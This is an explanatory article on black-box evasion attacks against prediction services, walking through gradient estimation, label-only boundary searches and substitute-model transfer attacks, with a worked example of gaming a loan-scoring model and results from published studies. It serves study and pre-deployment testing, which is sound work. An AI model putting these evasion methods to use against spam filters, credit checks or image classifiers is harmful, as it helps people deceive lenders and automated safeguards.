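# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Prediction APIs, and Sensitivity Testing Before Deployment

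## What is a black-box attack on a prediction service?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a large set of numbers, its parameters, to past examples. Many companies let outsiders use their models without giving them a copy. For example, a cloud provider may label customers' photographs, and a lender's website may score loan applications. The customer sends an input and receives a prediction through a prediction API (application programming interface). The owner keeps the rest private, including the parameters and the training data.

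A black-box attack on a prediction service is an attempt to get the prediction the attacker wants by altering the input, without access to the model's internals. The attacker sends queries that may each look much like any other customer's, and doesn't steal a password or break into a server.

Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, though they disagree about how much the term covers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines it broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the research it criticises uses the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. The broad definition fits prediction services better, since a person who invents an income on a loan application may never have filed an honest one. It also depends on who supplied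 the input and why, so a blurred photograph that a model misreads is an adversarial example only if somebody blurred it to cause the error.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. When a service has only two possible outcomes, as a lender's often does, there is only one wrong answer, so the distinction disappears.

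### What the service returns and what the attacker knows

Some prediction APIs return a score or probability for every possible class, such as 0.81 for cat and 0.12 for fox. Others return only the top few labels, with or without their scores, and some return only a single decision, such as "approved" or "declined". A score-based attack uses the scores, while a label-only attack (called "decision-based" or "hard-label" in many papers) uses only the decision.

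Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may have only query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and read the predictions. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or which features the model uses. Loan applicants are probably closer to grey-box attackers than the term "black-box" suggests, because the application form shows many of the model's inputs.

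Few real attackers have white-box access to a hosted model. Researchers study it because it provides a worst case for testing defences and makes the attacker's task easy to state. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its gradient, which measures how fast the output rises or falls when each input value alone changes slightly. The attacker can then use the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each value. An outsider cannot compute the gradient but can estimate it by querying the model.

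### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a lender looks at yearly income and total debt, both in thousands of dollars, and scores every applicant with this formula:

score = 30 + 0.6 × income − 1.5 × debt

The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 12 scores 30 + 30 − 18 = 42, so the website declines her and shows her the score but not the formula.

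She submits the form again with an income of 51 and the same debt, and the score is 42.6. Then she restores the income and enters a debt of 11, which gives 43.5. From these three queries, she learns that a thousand dollars less debt raises the score two and a half times as much as a thousand dollars more income. The two slopes, 0.6 and −1.5, are the gradient, which she has measured without seeing the model.

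She is 8 points short. If she changes only the debt, she must reduce it by 8 / 1.5, or about 5.3, to roughly 6.7. If she changes only the income, she must raise it by 8 / 0.6, or about 13.3, to roughly 63.3. Suppose the lender checks debts with a credit bureau but accepts the stated income without checking it. A dishonest applicant will then inflate the income, although the score responds less to it. A lender who studied only the gradient would miss this, because the answer that most affects the score may not be the most useful one to lie about.

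Applications that score exactly 50 lie on the line debt = 0.4 × income − 13.3. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's decision flips, and every attack of this kind tries to move an input across it. In a real model, the boundary is curved and the inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Slopes measured at one point are accurate only nearby, so the attacker has to measure them again as the input changes.

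Without the score, the same two probes are useless, since an income of 51 and a debt of 11 both return "declined". She has to make larger changes, so she tries incomes of 70, 60, 65 and 62.5. The service approves 70 and 65 and declines the other two. After these four queries she knows where the boundary lies to within 2,500 dollars of income, but she knows nothing about the effect of debt.

The query budget is the number of predictions an attacker can obtain before cost, limits or detection stop the search. It hardly matters when a model has two inputs, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 separate values, and probing each one once would take that many queries just to estimate the gradient at a single point. Much of the research on black-box attacks therefore aims to use fewer queries. One approach is to practise the attack on a different model. Nicolas Papernot and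 colleagues trained a substitute model, which the attacker controls, on the target's answers.

The lender can run the same probes before any applicant does. Patrick Hall, a data scientist, has proposed that owners attack their own models this way, as white-hat testing, and fix the flaws they find.

### How large a change, and by what measure

Papers report how far an adversarial example lies from the original input as its perturbation size. The figure depends on the measure. For the applicant above, three common measures pick out three different "smallest" changes that reach a score of 50:

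| What the measure counts | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Resulting form (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed (ℓ0) | one answer, either of the two | 63.3 and 12, or 50 and 6.7 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 4.95 | 51.8 and 7.4 |
| Largest change to any single value (ℓ∞) | 3.8 | 53.8 and 8.2 |

With images, researchers use these distances as a rough proxy for what a person can see. The attacker starts from a given photograph and must change the model's label while keeping the altered copy looking the same to a person. Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers have to follow this rule. They give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs to get it past an automated copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will accept noticeable changes as long as they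 can follow the fight.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attacker is given an input and may change it only in ways nobody could detect. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has more freedom, because they can make visible changes as long as the content is preserved. Other attackers may submit any input that a person would take for a real one, or any input that carries a working payload, such as malware that still runs. The least restricted attackers may submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues offer these as sketches and say they don't fully understand the systems they describe, but the sorting is useful because it makes researchers specify which attacker they are studying.

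A loan application belongs near the looser end. The lender has no original to compare the form with, unless it keeps the applicant's earlier attempts and checks them for differences. An income of $63,300 looks as plausible as one of $50,000. But if the credit bureau has the applicant's true debt, the lender may immediately detect even a small error in the reported figure. The limits are therefore which answers an applicant can change or misreport (the mutable features), how much money or effort that takes, and the penalty for being caught. None of the three distances in the table measures these limits.

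In *Attacking Machine Learning Models for Social Good*, Belavadi, Zhou and colleagues replace distance with such a cost. For each answer on a credit application, they tabulate the cost of changing any value to any other. Leaving an answer unchanged has zero cost, and an impossible or illegal change has infinite cost. The search then looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost, weighting each answer by importance, that makes the model output "approved". The mathematics is close to that of an image attack, but the hard part is now filling in the table, which requires knowledge of the law and the lender's checks as well as the model.

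### Lying and improving

The applicant can also cross the boundary by paying off 5,400 dollars of debt, which brings her score to 50.1. The model receives the same two numbers as it would if she had lied about the debt, so it returns the same score. This is not an attack, because her form is true and the lender wanted applicants with less debt to score higher.

The two cases differ in whether the form matches the facts, which the lender cannot tell from the score. Checking requires a payslip or a bureau record. The cases also differ somewhat in cost, since the lie is nearly free until somebody checks it, while the repayment takes 5,400 dollars. Belavadi and colleagues similarly note that cutting debt relative to income may help an application but not be feasible for the applicant.

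One study of these attacks looked only for legitimate changes to an application. The researchers note that lying about income on a credit card application may be illegal, but anyone may open a free checking account to improve a credit score. They tested 125 applicants from the German Credit dataset, a public collection of loan records, whom a model had correctly classified as bad credit. They allowed changes to six answers, such as the length of the loan and the applicant's savings. Changing only the stated purpose of the loan flipped the classification for 20% of these applicants. Changing only the loan's duration flipped it for 10.4%, the savings entry for 8.8%, and the telephone entry for 4.8%.

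These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's aim of doing good. The model had classified all 125 applicants correctly, according to the dataset's labels, so a flipped decision is a new error unless the change also made the applicant a safer borrower. More savings might do that. A different loan purpose might too, if the applicant really decides to borrow for something else. But applicants can change the stated purpose on the form without changing their plans, and changing the stated purpose was the most effective of the six changes.

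The telephone is harder to classify. An applicant who gets a telephone and reports it has told the truth, but is probably no more likely to repay. The fault is in the model, which rewards a sign of creditworthiness that people can acquire without becoming more creditworthy. Whether to call this gaming is partly a matter of taste. Better checking could catch a false income but not this, and unlike a repaid debt, this needs a remedy. An owner who tests a model before release would want to know about the telephone as much as about false incomes, because both lead to bad loans.

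### From spam filters to neural networks

The problem became practical with spam filters, which worked well until spammers learned to break up suspicious words with punctuation and add innocent ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game between two players, each with their own gains and losses. The filter in the paper used naive Bayes, which gives each word a positive or negative weight based on how much more or less often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and rejects the message if the sum passes a threshold. If a message scores 3 points above the threshold, adding six innocent words with a weight of −0.5 each brings it down to the threshold.

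With every change to a message, the spammer loses something, such as some of the advertisement's power to sell. The spammer's best plan is therefore to find the changes that get the message through with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery. Dalvi and colleagues worked out this plan and built a filter that anticipates it. In their experiments, the filter could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. They assumed that each side knows everything relevant about the other, which makes their spammer a white-box attacker, but they conceded that this is unlikely in practice. Soon afterwards, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and asked what an attacker could learn by querying the filter.

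In 2013 the subject reached neural networks, the models behind modern image recognition. Two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found that one can use the gradient to search for adversarial examples, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. Szegedy's group, which coined the term "adversarial example", took an image x and looked for the smallest alteration r that produces a chosen wrong label t:

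minimise the ℓ2 size of r, subject to: the model labels x + r as t

This is a targeted attack that measures the size of a perturbation by straight-line distance. Biggio's group worked with models that separate malicious inputs from benign ones. They pushed the model's output as far towards "benign" as they could, so that the model would classify the malicious example as benign with high confidence. Both methods need white-box access. Szegedy's images were surprising because a change too faint for a person to notice could alter the label given by an accurate network.

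A defence called adversarial training soon followed the attack. The model's owner generates adversarial examples during training and includes them, correctly labelled, in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the few defences that have remained effective, but it requires a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

### Where NIST places these attacks

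NIST's voluntary taxonomy gives the field a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive models, which classify or estimate, from generative ones such as chatbots. They then classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, control and knowledge. Altering an input to a trained predictive model is called "evasion" (NISTAML.022). Evasion with only query access has its own entry, black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), which they divide into score-based and decision-based attacks. Both entries come under integrity violations, in which a model produces the attacker's preferred output instead of the correct one.

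The same scheme distinguishes evasion attacks from two related kinds. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data before the model is in service. In a privacy attack, someone queries the model to learn its parameters or training data, and these queries can look just like those of an evasion attack. Privacy and evasion attacks are hard to separate in practice because an attacker may copy a model in order to evade it.

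Most of this literature is about images. Vassilev and colleagues cite only one study of evasion in financial applications in their overview of data types. This matters for credit models, because most success rates and query counts come from a setting where an attacker can change every pixel and no one verifies them.

The 2025 edition is still the current final version. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a public draft of its successor, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf as well as making predictions, and adds an index of these attacks. It also uses "SI" instead of "AI", following a September order from President Trump. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order required all executive departments and agencies to make this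 change. NIST's announcement mentions no change to the terms for evasion, and "evasion" is still among the draft's keywords (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

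## How can an attacker search using only the service's answers?

The loan applicant who saw only "approved" or "declined" learned from four queries roughly how much income she needed, but nothing about the effect of her debt. In 2005, Lowd and Meek showed how an attacker can learn the rest from yes-or-no answers. Their method is for linear models, which, like the lender's formula, compare a weighted sum of an input's features with a threshold. The attacker needs one input that the model accepts and one that it rejects.

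The attacker first turns the rejected input into the accepted one, changing one value at a time and sending a query after each change. At some point the answer flips, so the last value changed must have a nonzero weight. With n values, this takes at most n queries. The attacker then adjusts that value until the input lies almost on the decision boundary, moves it one unit away, and changes each of the other values in turn until the answer flips again. A value that needs only a small change has a large weight.

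With a debt of 12, the applicant's boundary lies at an income of 63.3. She lowers the income to 62.3, then lowers the debt until the answer flips at 11.6. Cutting debt by 0.4 has the same effect as raising income by 1, so debt has 2.5 times the weight of income. With scores, she could have found the same ratio in three queries.

The weights are only a means to an end, because the attacker wants the cheapest input that the model accepts. Lowd and Meek write the cost as a weighted sum:

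cost = a₁ × |change in value 1| + a₂ × |change in value 2| + …

Each a is the cost of changing that value by one unit. If the model and the cost are both linear, the attacker minimizes cost by changing only the value with the highest ratio of weight to a, because that moves the score most per unit of cost. For the applicant, that value is debt, unless the credit bureau's check makes misstating debt by a thousand dollars more than 2.5 times as costly as misstating income by the same amount. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

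Spam filters are harder because a word is either in the message or not, so the attacker cannot change it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the attacker can search without knowing which words matter. They start from a legitimate message that the filter accepts and make it more like the spam, by undoing differences one at a time or replacing two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepts the message. If all word changes count equally, the final message differs from the spam by at most twice the minimum number of words needed to pass the filter.

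In practice, the attack came closer to the minimum than that. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum-entropy, on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and attacked each 1,000 times with each of three word lists. More than half of the disguised messages needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack took 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy) because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the filter's answer.

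*Adversarial Learning* left models with curved boundaries to later work. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to models whose accepted or rejected inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. Its algorithms also use polynomially many queries to find an input that evades the model with close to the smallest change needed, without reconstructing the boundary. Later attacks on neural networks likewise look for a small change that moves one particular input across the boundary, without mapping the rest of it.

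### Measuring slopes from scores

When a service returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences, nudging each value up and down and comparing the results:

slope in value i ≈ [P(x + h·eᵢ) − P(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here P is the score of the class the attacker wants, h is a small number, and eᵢ is a change of one unit in value i alone. The loan applicant used a one-sided version, which is exact for a linear model. The two-sided version is more accurate on a curved surface, but it takes two queries per value.

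A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one gradient estimate takes 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many such estimates. In 2017 Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues published an attack called ZOO (for "zeroth order optimization", optimising a function from its values alone), which measures and adjusts a few values at a time instead of measuring the whole gradient before each step. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that ZOO produced targeted examples for models of small images, but only untargeted ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

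Ilyas and colleagues took a cheaper route, which was to change all the values at once in random directions. The method comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of techniques for optimising a function without its gradient. The attacker draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes:

estimated gradient = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

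The bracket, divided by 2σ, is roughly the slope of the score along direction uᵢ, which combines the effects of all the values. To separate these effects, the attacker multiplies the slope by uᵢ and averages over many directions. The square of an entry of uᵢ averages 1 and the product of two different entries averages 0, so the average contains a separate slope for each value. Strictly, this is the gradient of a slightly smoothed score, averaged over noisy copies of the image.

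The lender's formula shows the cancelling on a small scale. Raising income and debt together by 1 changes the score by −0.9. Raising income by 1 and cutting debt by 1 changes it by 2.1. Multiply each slope by its direction and average the two:

½ × [−0.9 × (1, 1) + 2.1 × (1, −1)] = (0.6, −1.5)

These are the two weights in the formula. The method saves nothing with two inputs, but with 268,203 the attacker stops long before the directions cover the space and accepts a rough estimate. Ilyas and colleagues sampled only 50 points for each estimate. Such an estimate is wrong about most individual pixels, but it points uphill on average, and the errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps with fresh random directions. After each step, the attacker trims every pixel value back to within the permitted distance of the original.

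They estimate that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation methods such as ZOO. This is not a measured comparison, because ZOO limits the straight-line distance from the original input, while their attack limits the largest change to any single value.

An attacker can also search without using slopes. In random search, the attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the score moves the right way. Each trial takes one query. Square Attack, a random search that Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, shifts the colours in a randomly placed square by the largest permitted amount and uses smaller squares as the search goes on. An earlier local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, which alters only a small share of the pixels, needed 17,000 queries on average to fool a model for 32-by-32-pixel images and succeeded 70% of the time.

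### What less information costs the attacker

Ilyas and colleagues tested how much harder the attack becomes as the service reveals less. They attacked one ImageNet model, Inception-v3, under three sets of rules. Each time, the attacker had to make the model give a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 of the 255 brightness levels). The last column of the table estimates the cost using a price they quote for a different service, Clarifai's image filter, which at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

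| What the attacker sees | Images attacked | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The attacker in the first row uses the NES estimate directly. Ilyas and colleagues call this the query-limited setting because only the number of queries constrains the attacker. An attacker with less information has to work around a missing score. If a service lists only its top classes, a photograph of skiers gets no score for "dog", so the attacker can't estimate which changes to the image would raise that score.

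In this partial-information setting, the attack therefore starts with a photograph of a dog instead of the skiers. It moves each pixel slightly closer to the photograph of the skiers, uses NES to raise the "dog" score again, and repeats. "Dog" must stay in the list the service returns at every step. By the end, the picture looks like the skiers, but the service still labels it "dog".

In the label-only setting, the service doesn't return even the top score, so the attacker has to estimate a substitute. They make many copies of the current image, add random noise to each, and count how many still get the wanted label. An image far inside the "dog" region keeps its label under noise, while one near the edge often loses it, so the count behaves much like a score. Each count took 50 noisy copies, and the median number of queries rose by a factor of 54, so the copies probably account for nearly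 all of the increase.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information attack on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. It was a harder target than Inception-v3 because Google published no full list of its labels, the number of labels returned varied from image to image, and the confidence scores did not add up to one. The service labelled a photograph of skiers "skiing" and "ski". The attack produced an image that still looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the laboratory test. They show one such image and give no query count for it, so this shows that the attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often it works or how many queries it needs.

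### Searching with labels alone

Finite differences fail when the service returns only a label, as the applicant found, because a small change to the input rarely alters the label. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe the attacker's problem as minimising a step function, which is flat except where it jumps. A label-only search therefore has to stay in the narrow zone around the boundary between labels, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains.

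An attacker needs few queries to find the boundary between two labels. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels, queries the point halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the label changes. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1024 of its length. An applicant who knows that the lender declines an income of $50,000 and approves $70,000 can locate the boundary to within $20 in ten queries. If the line between the two inputs crosses the boundary several times, halving finds one crossing, which may not be the nearest.

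Finding the point on the boundary closest to the original input takes the most queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first to do this for neural networks on full-size photographs using labels alone. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, which can be random noise for an untargeted attack or any picture of the target class for a targeted one. In each round, the attacker takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

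The attack adjusts its step size as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all small sideways steps should stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curve, and the attack shortens them.

The final images were about as close to the originals as those of the best white-box attacks at the time, but finding them took far more work. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet model, Brendel and colleagues counted 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. The 1.2 million queries were for running the search until the image could not be improved further, and an attacker who only wants to fool people can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the image after about 10,000 queries would have looked to people like a tiger cat, with no trace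 of the Dalmatian that the search started from, but the model still returned "Dalmatian".

Much of the waste comes from rejected steps, each of which uses one query and makes no progress. Three later attacks make better use of each answer.

OPT, the attack of Cheng, Le and colleagues, searches over directions instead of images. For every direction θ from the original input x₀, with true label y₀, it defines a distance:

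g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which the label of x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖ is no longer y₀

This distance, g, usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, even though the label changes abruptly, so the attacker again has a slope to follow. In the loan example, g is 13.3 for the direction "more income", 5.3 for "less debt", and 4.95 for the best mixture of the two. OPT measures g by moving outwards until the label changes and then halving the last interval. It estimates the slope of g from random directions, much as NES does with scores. The drawback is that each value of g takes a series of queries.

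*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of these measurements. To improve a direction, the attacker needs to know only whether a slightly different one reaches the boundary sooner, and can find out with a single query at the old distance in the new direction. Suppose the applicant knows that cutting her debt by 5.33 gets her approved. She tilts the direction a little towards higher income and goes the same distance, which gives an income of 51.05 and a debt of 6.77. The lender approves, so the boundary is nearer in the new direction. If she had tilted towards lower income, the lender would have declined. Sign-OPT makes 200 of these one-query comparisons, adds up the tilts with a plus sign for each approval and a minus sign for each refusal, and turns the direction towards the total.

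HopSkipJump works from a point x on the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, send B slightly altered copies of that point in random directions u₁ to u_B and average the answers:

estimated direction = (1 / B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

Here φ is +1 if the service gives the copy the wrong label the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't. The formula is close to the NES one but uses a yes or no in place of the score. It works only at the boundary, because anywhere else nearly all the answers agree and the average is noise.

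On the lender's boundary, more income with less debt gets an approval, and more income with more debt gets a refusal. Reversing the refused change and averaging it with the approved one gives (0, −1), which means "less debt". A rejected copy now provides as much information as an accepted one. The result is a rough estimate of the true direction, (0.37, −0.93), and more copies would improve it. HopSkipJump steps in the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong-label region. It then uses halving to find the boundary on the line back to the original image, and starts the next round from there.

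None of these attacks requires the model to have a gradient. This matters for lenders because many models of tabular data are sets of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Cheng, Le and colleagues ran OPT against boosted decision trees trained on a two-class physics dataset. The average distance between the original and altered inputs was 0.35 after about 4,200 queries and 0.17 after about 29,600.

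### Comparing the query counts

A fair comparison fixes the model, the images and the perturbation size, and then asks how many attempts succeed within a given number of queries. Cheng, Singh and colleagues did this for 100 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50. An attempt counted as a success if it produced any wrong label within a straight-line distance of 3.0:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
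|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 16.6% | 41.6% |
| OPT | 2% | 14% | 34% |
| Sign-OPT | 8% | 50% | 90% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack, a standard white-box attack, reached 80% at the same distance, so enough queries made up for Sign-OPT's lack of information.

HopSkipJump is missing from this table, but Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran their own comparison on ResNet-50. They report the median distance, which is the size within which half of the attempts succeed:

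| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

The two tables don't establish that HopSkipJump does in 5,000 queries what takes Sign-OPT 30,000, because their results for the Boundary Attack, which appears in both, don't match. In the second table, half of the Boundary Attack's attempts came within 2.71 after 20,000 queries. In the first, only 16.6% came within 3.0 after 30,000. A different choice of photographs, starting images or pixel scaling could each produce such a gap, and it isn't clear from the papers which one did.

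In a third test, reported in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) gave each attack 1,000 queries per image on ResNet-50. HopSkipJump came within a distance of 10 on 14.8% of the images, whereas Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had found that it came within 9.75 on half of theirs. Query counts can therefore be compared only within a single study. In both tables, though, the newer attack beats the Boundary Attack and OPT by a wide margin. When Cheng, Singh and colleagues compared Sign-OPT with HopSkipJump on small images, the two used about the same number of queries, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change.

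The same 2021 study introduced the Bayes Attack, which was meant for tight budgets. Instead of adjusting all 150,528 values of an image, it searches among smooth, low-frequency patterns that about a thousand numbers describe. It also keeps a statistical model of which patterns are worth trying next. Its success rates on ResNet-50 show how much depends on the permitted distance:

| Attack, with 1,000 queries | Within 5 | Within 10 | Within 20 |
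|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 8.5% | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| OPT | 7.6% | 15.8% | 32.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 7.0% | 14.8% | 28.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 13.7% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Bayes Attack | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |

Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 5 shifts each value by about 3 of 255 brightness levels, and a distance of 20 by about 13. On the same model, the Bayes Attack fools one image in five when the distance limit is 5 and two in three when it is 20.

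Shukla and colleagues also report that the Bayes Attack needed an average of 55 queries at the largest distance, but that average covers only successful attempts. The attack failed on a third of the images after using all 1,000 queries on each, so overall it used several hundred queries per success. The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks matters at least as much. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance was 0.84 when any wrong label was acceptable and 10.95 when it had to produce a particular one.

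### Newer attacks

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) has since reduced the number of queries needed to compare two directions to about four on average. The attack tests both directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, the attacker knows that direction is better without finding exactly where either meets the boundary. If both change the label, the attack shortens the distance and tries again, and if neither does, it lengthens the distance and tries again.

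Work since 2025 has concentrated on the search along rays from the original image that OPT introduced. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization* helps that search find a good direction sooner. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) speeds it up with information from substitute models. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) aims for label-only attacks that need fewer queries and have a theoretical grounding, and *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses the harder targeted case by looking for a diverse set of directions. The older methods are still available, so their query counts are best read as upper limits on what an attacker needs today, which is probably fewer.

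### What a query costs

Whether 10,000 queries are practical depends on their price and how quickly the service accepts them. At the Clarifai price, they cost $24. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service allowed in 2019, they take less than six minutes, while the 1.2 million queries of a full Boundary Attack take about 11 hours. A spammer can open a test account behind the filter and send it messages at almost no cost, so Lowd and Meek's median of 10,000 queries was practical even in 2005.

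For a loan applicant, each query is an application, possibly with a name and a credit check attached. A lender would notice long before she reached the 4,200 queries that OPT used on boosted trees. But she has perhaps twenty answers to vary, compared with an image's 150,528 pixel values, and any plausible form that gets approved is enough. If the lender's website also offers an instant quote that asks for no name and returns a score, she can use 21 queries to measure how changing each of the twenty answers separately on a given form affects the score.

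## How does a substitute model reduce the need for queries?

The attacks described so far start again with every new input. If HopSkipJump uses 5,000 queries to disguise one photograph, it will use about as many on the next. With a substitute model, the attacker makes most of the queries once, to train the substitute. The attacker then builds adversarial examples on the substitute with white-box methods, which need no queries to the target, and sends the target only the finished examples. The attack works if these examples transfer, meaning that they fool the target as well as the substitute.

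Szegedy's group had already found that a model trained separately for the same task could serve as a substitute. But training one required a large set of labelled examples, which an outsider may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues avoided this requirement in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016; conference version 2017) by using the target's own answers as the labels.

### Training on the target's answers

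The attacker begins with a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and queries the target for their labels. They train a substitute on the labeled inputs, add new inputs, query the target for the new labels, and train again. The attacker has to guess what kind of model to use, but the task narrows the options. For images, attackers usually choose a convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns.

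The difficulty is choosing which inputs to add. Trying everything is impossible, since an image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target normally handles. They used the substitute's own gradient instead:

new input = x + λ × sign(slope of the substitute's score at x)

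The attacker looks at the score that the substitute gives to the label the target returned for x, and shifts every pixel of x by the same small amount λ, up where a brighter pixel raises that score and down where it lowers it. The substitute's output changes fastest in this direction, so the target's labels are most useful there for getting the substitute's boundaries right. The old inputs stay in the set, so it doubles each round. A set of 100 inputs grows to 6,400 after six rounds.

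### Attacking the substitute

The attacker has all the substitute's parameters and can use any white-box attack on it. Papernot and colleagues mostly used the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had introduced earlier. It takes a single step:

altered input = x + ε × sign(slope of the substitute's error at x)

The error measures how far the substitute's output is from the correct label. Each pixel's value changes by exactly ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

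The loan example shows why a crude copy may be good enough. Suppose the declined applicant trains a substitute that gives income a weight of 0.3 and debt a weight of −2.5, when the lender's real weights are 0.6 and −1.5. Both weights are badly wrong but have the right signs, so she follows the method and raises her income and cuts her debt by equal amounts. A change of 3.9 in each takes her real score from 42 to 50.2, and the lender approves. The substitute is less useful for choosing the size of the change, because if its boundary is too close, she may stop at 3 and score only 48.3. An attacker who cannot check each attempt therefore has a reason to change the input more than the substitute indicates.

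Papernot and colleagues also tried a method that changes a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel a little. For the same total change, examples from the two methods transferred about equally well.

### The tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

The first commercial target was MetaMind, a service that automatically trained neural networks on customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and after 36 hours they had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could query it for labels but could not see its architecture, parameters or how MetaMind had trained it.

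The researchers trained two substitutes, one starting from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the first substitute labelled 81.20% of the remaining test images correctly and the second 67.00%. They then used each substitute to alter all 10,000 test images, with ε set to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. It would have misclassified about 5% of the images without any alteration.

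The attack was untargeted, but the wrong answers were concentrated on a few digits. At a change of 0.25, the model classified 89% of the 3s as 8s. With larger changes, it classified most digits as 4 or 8.

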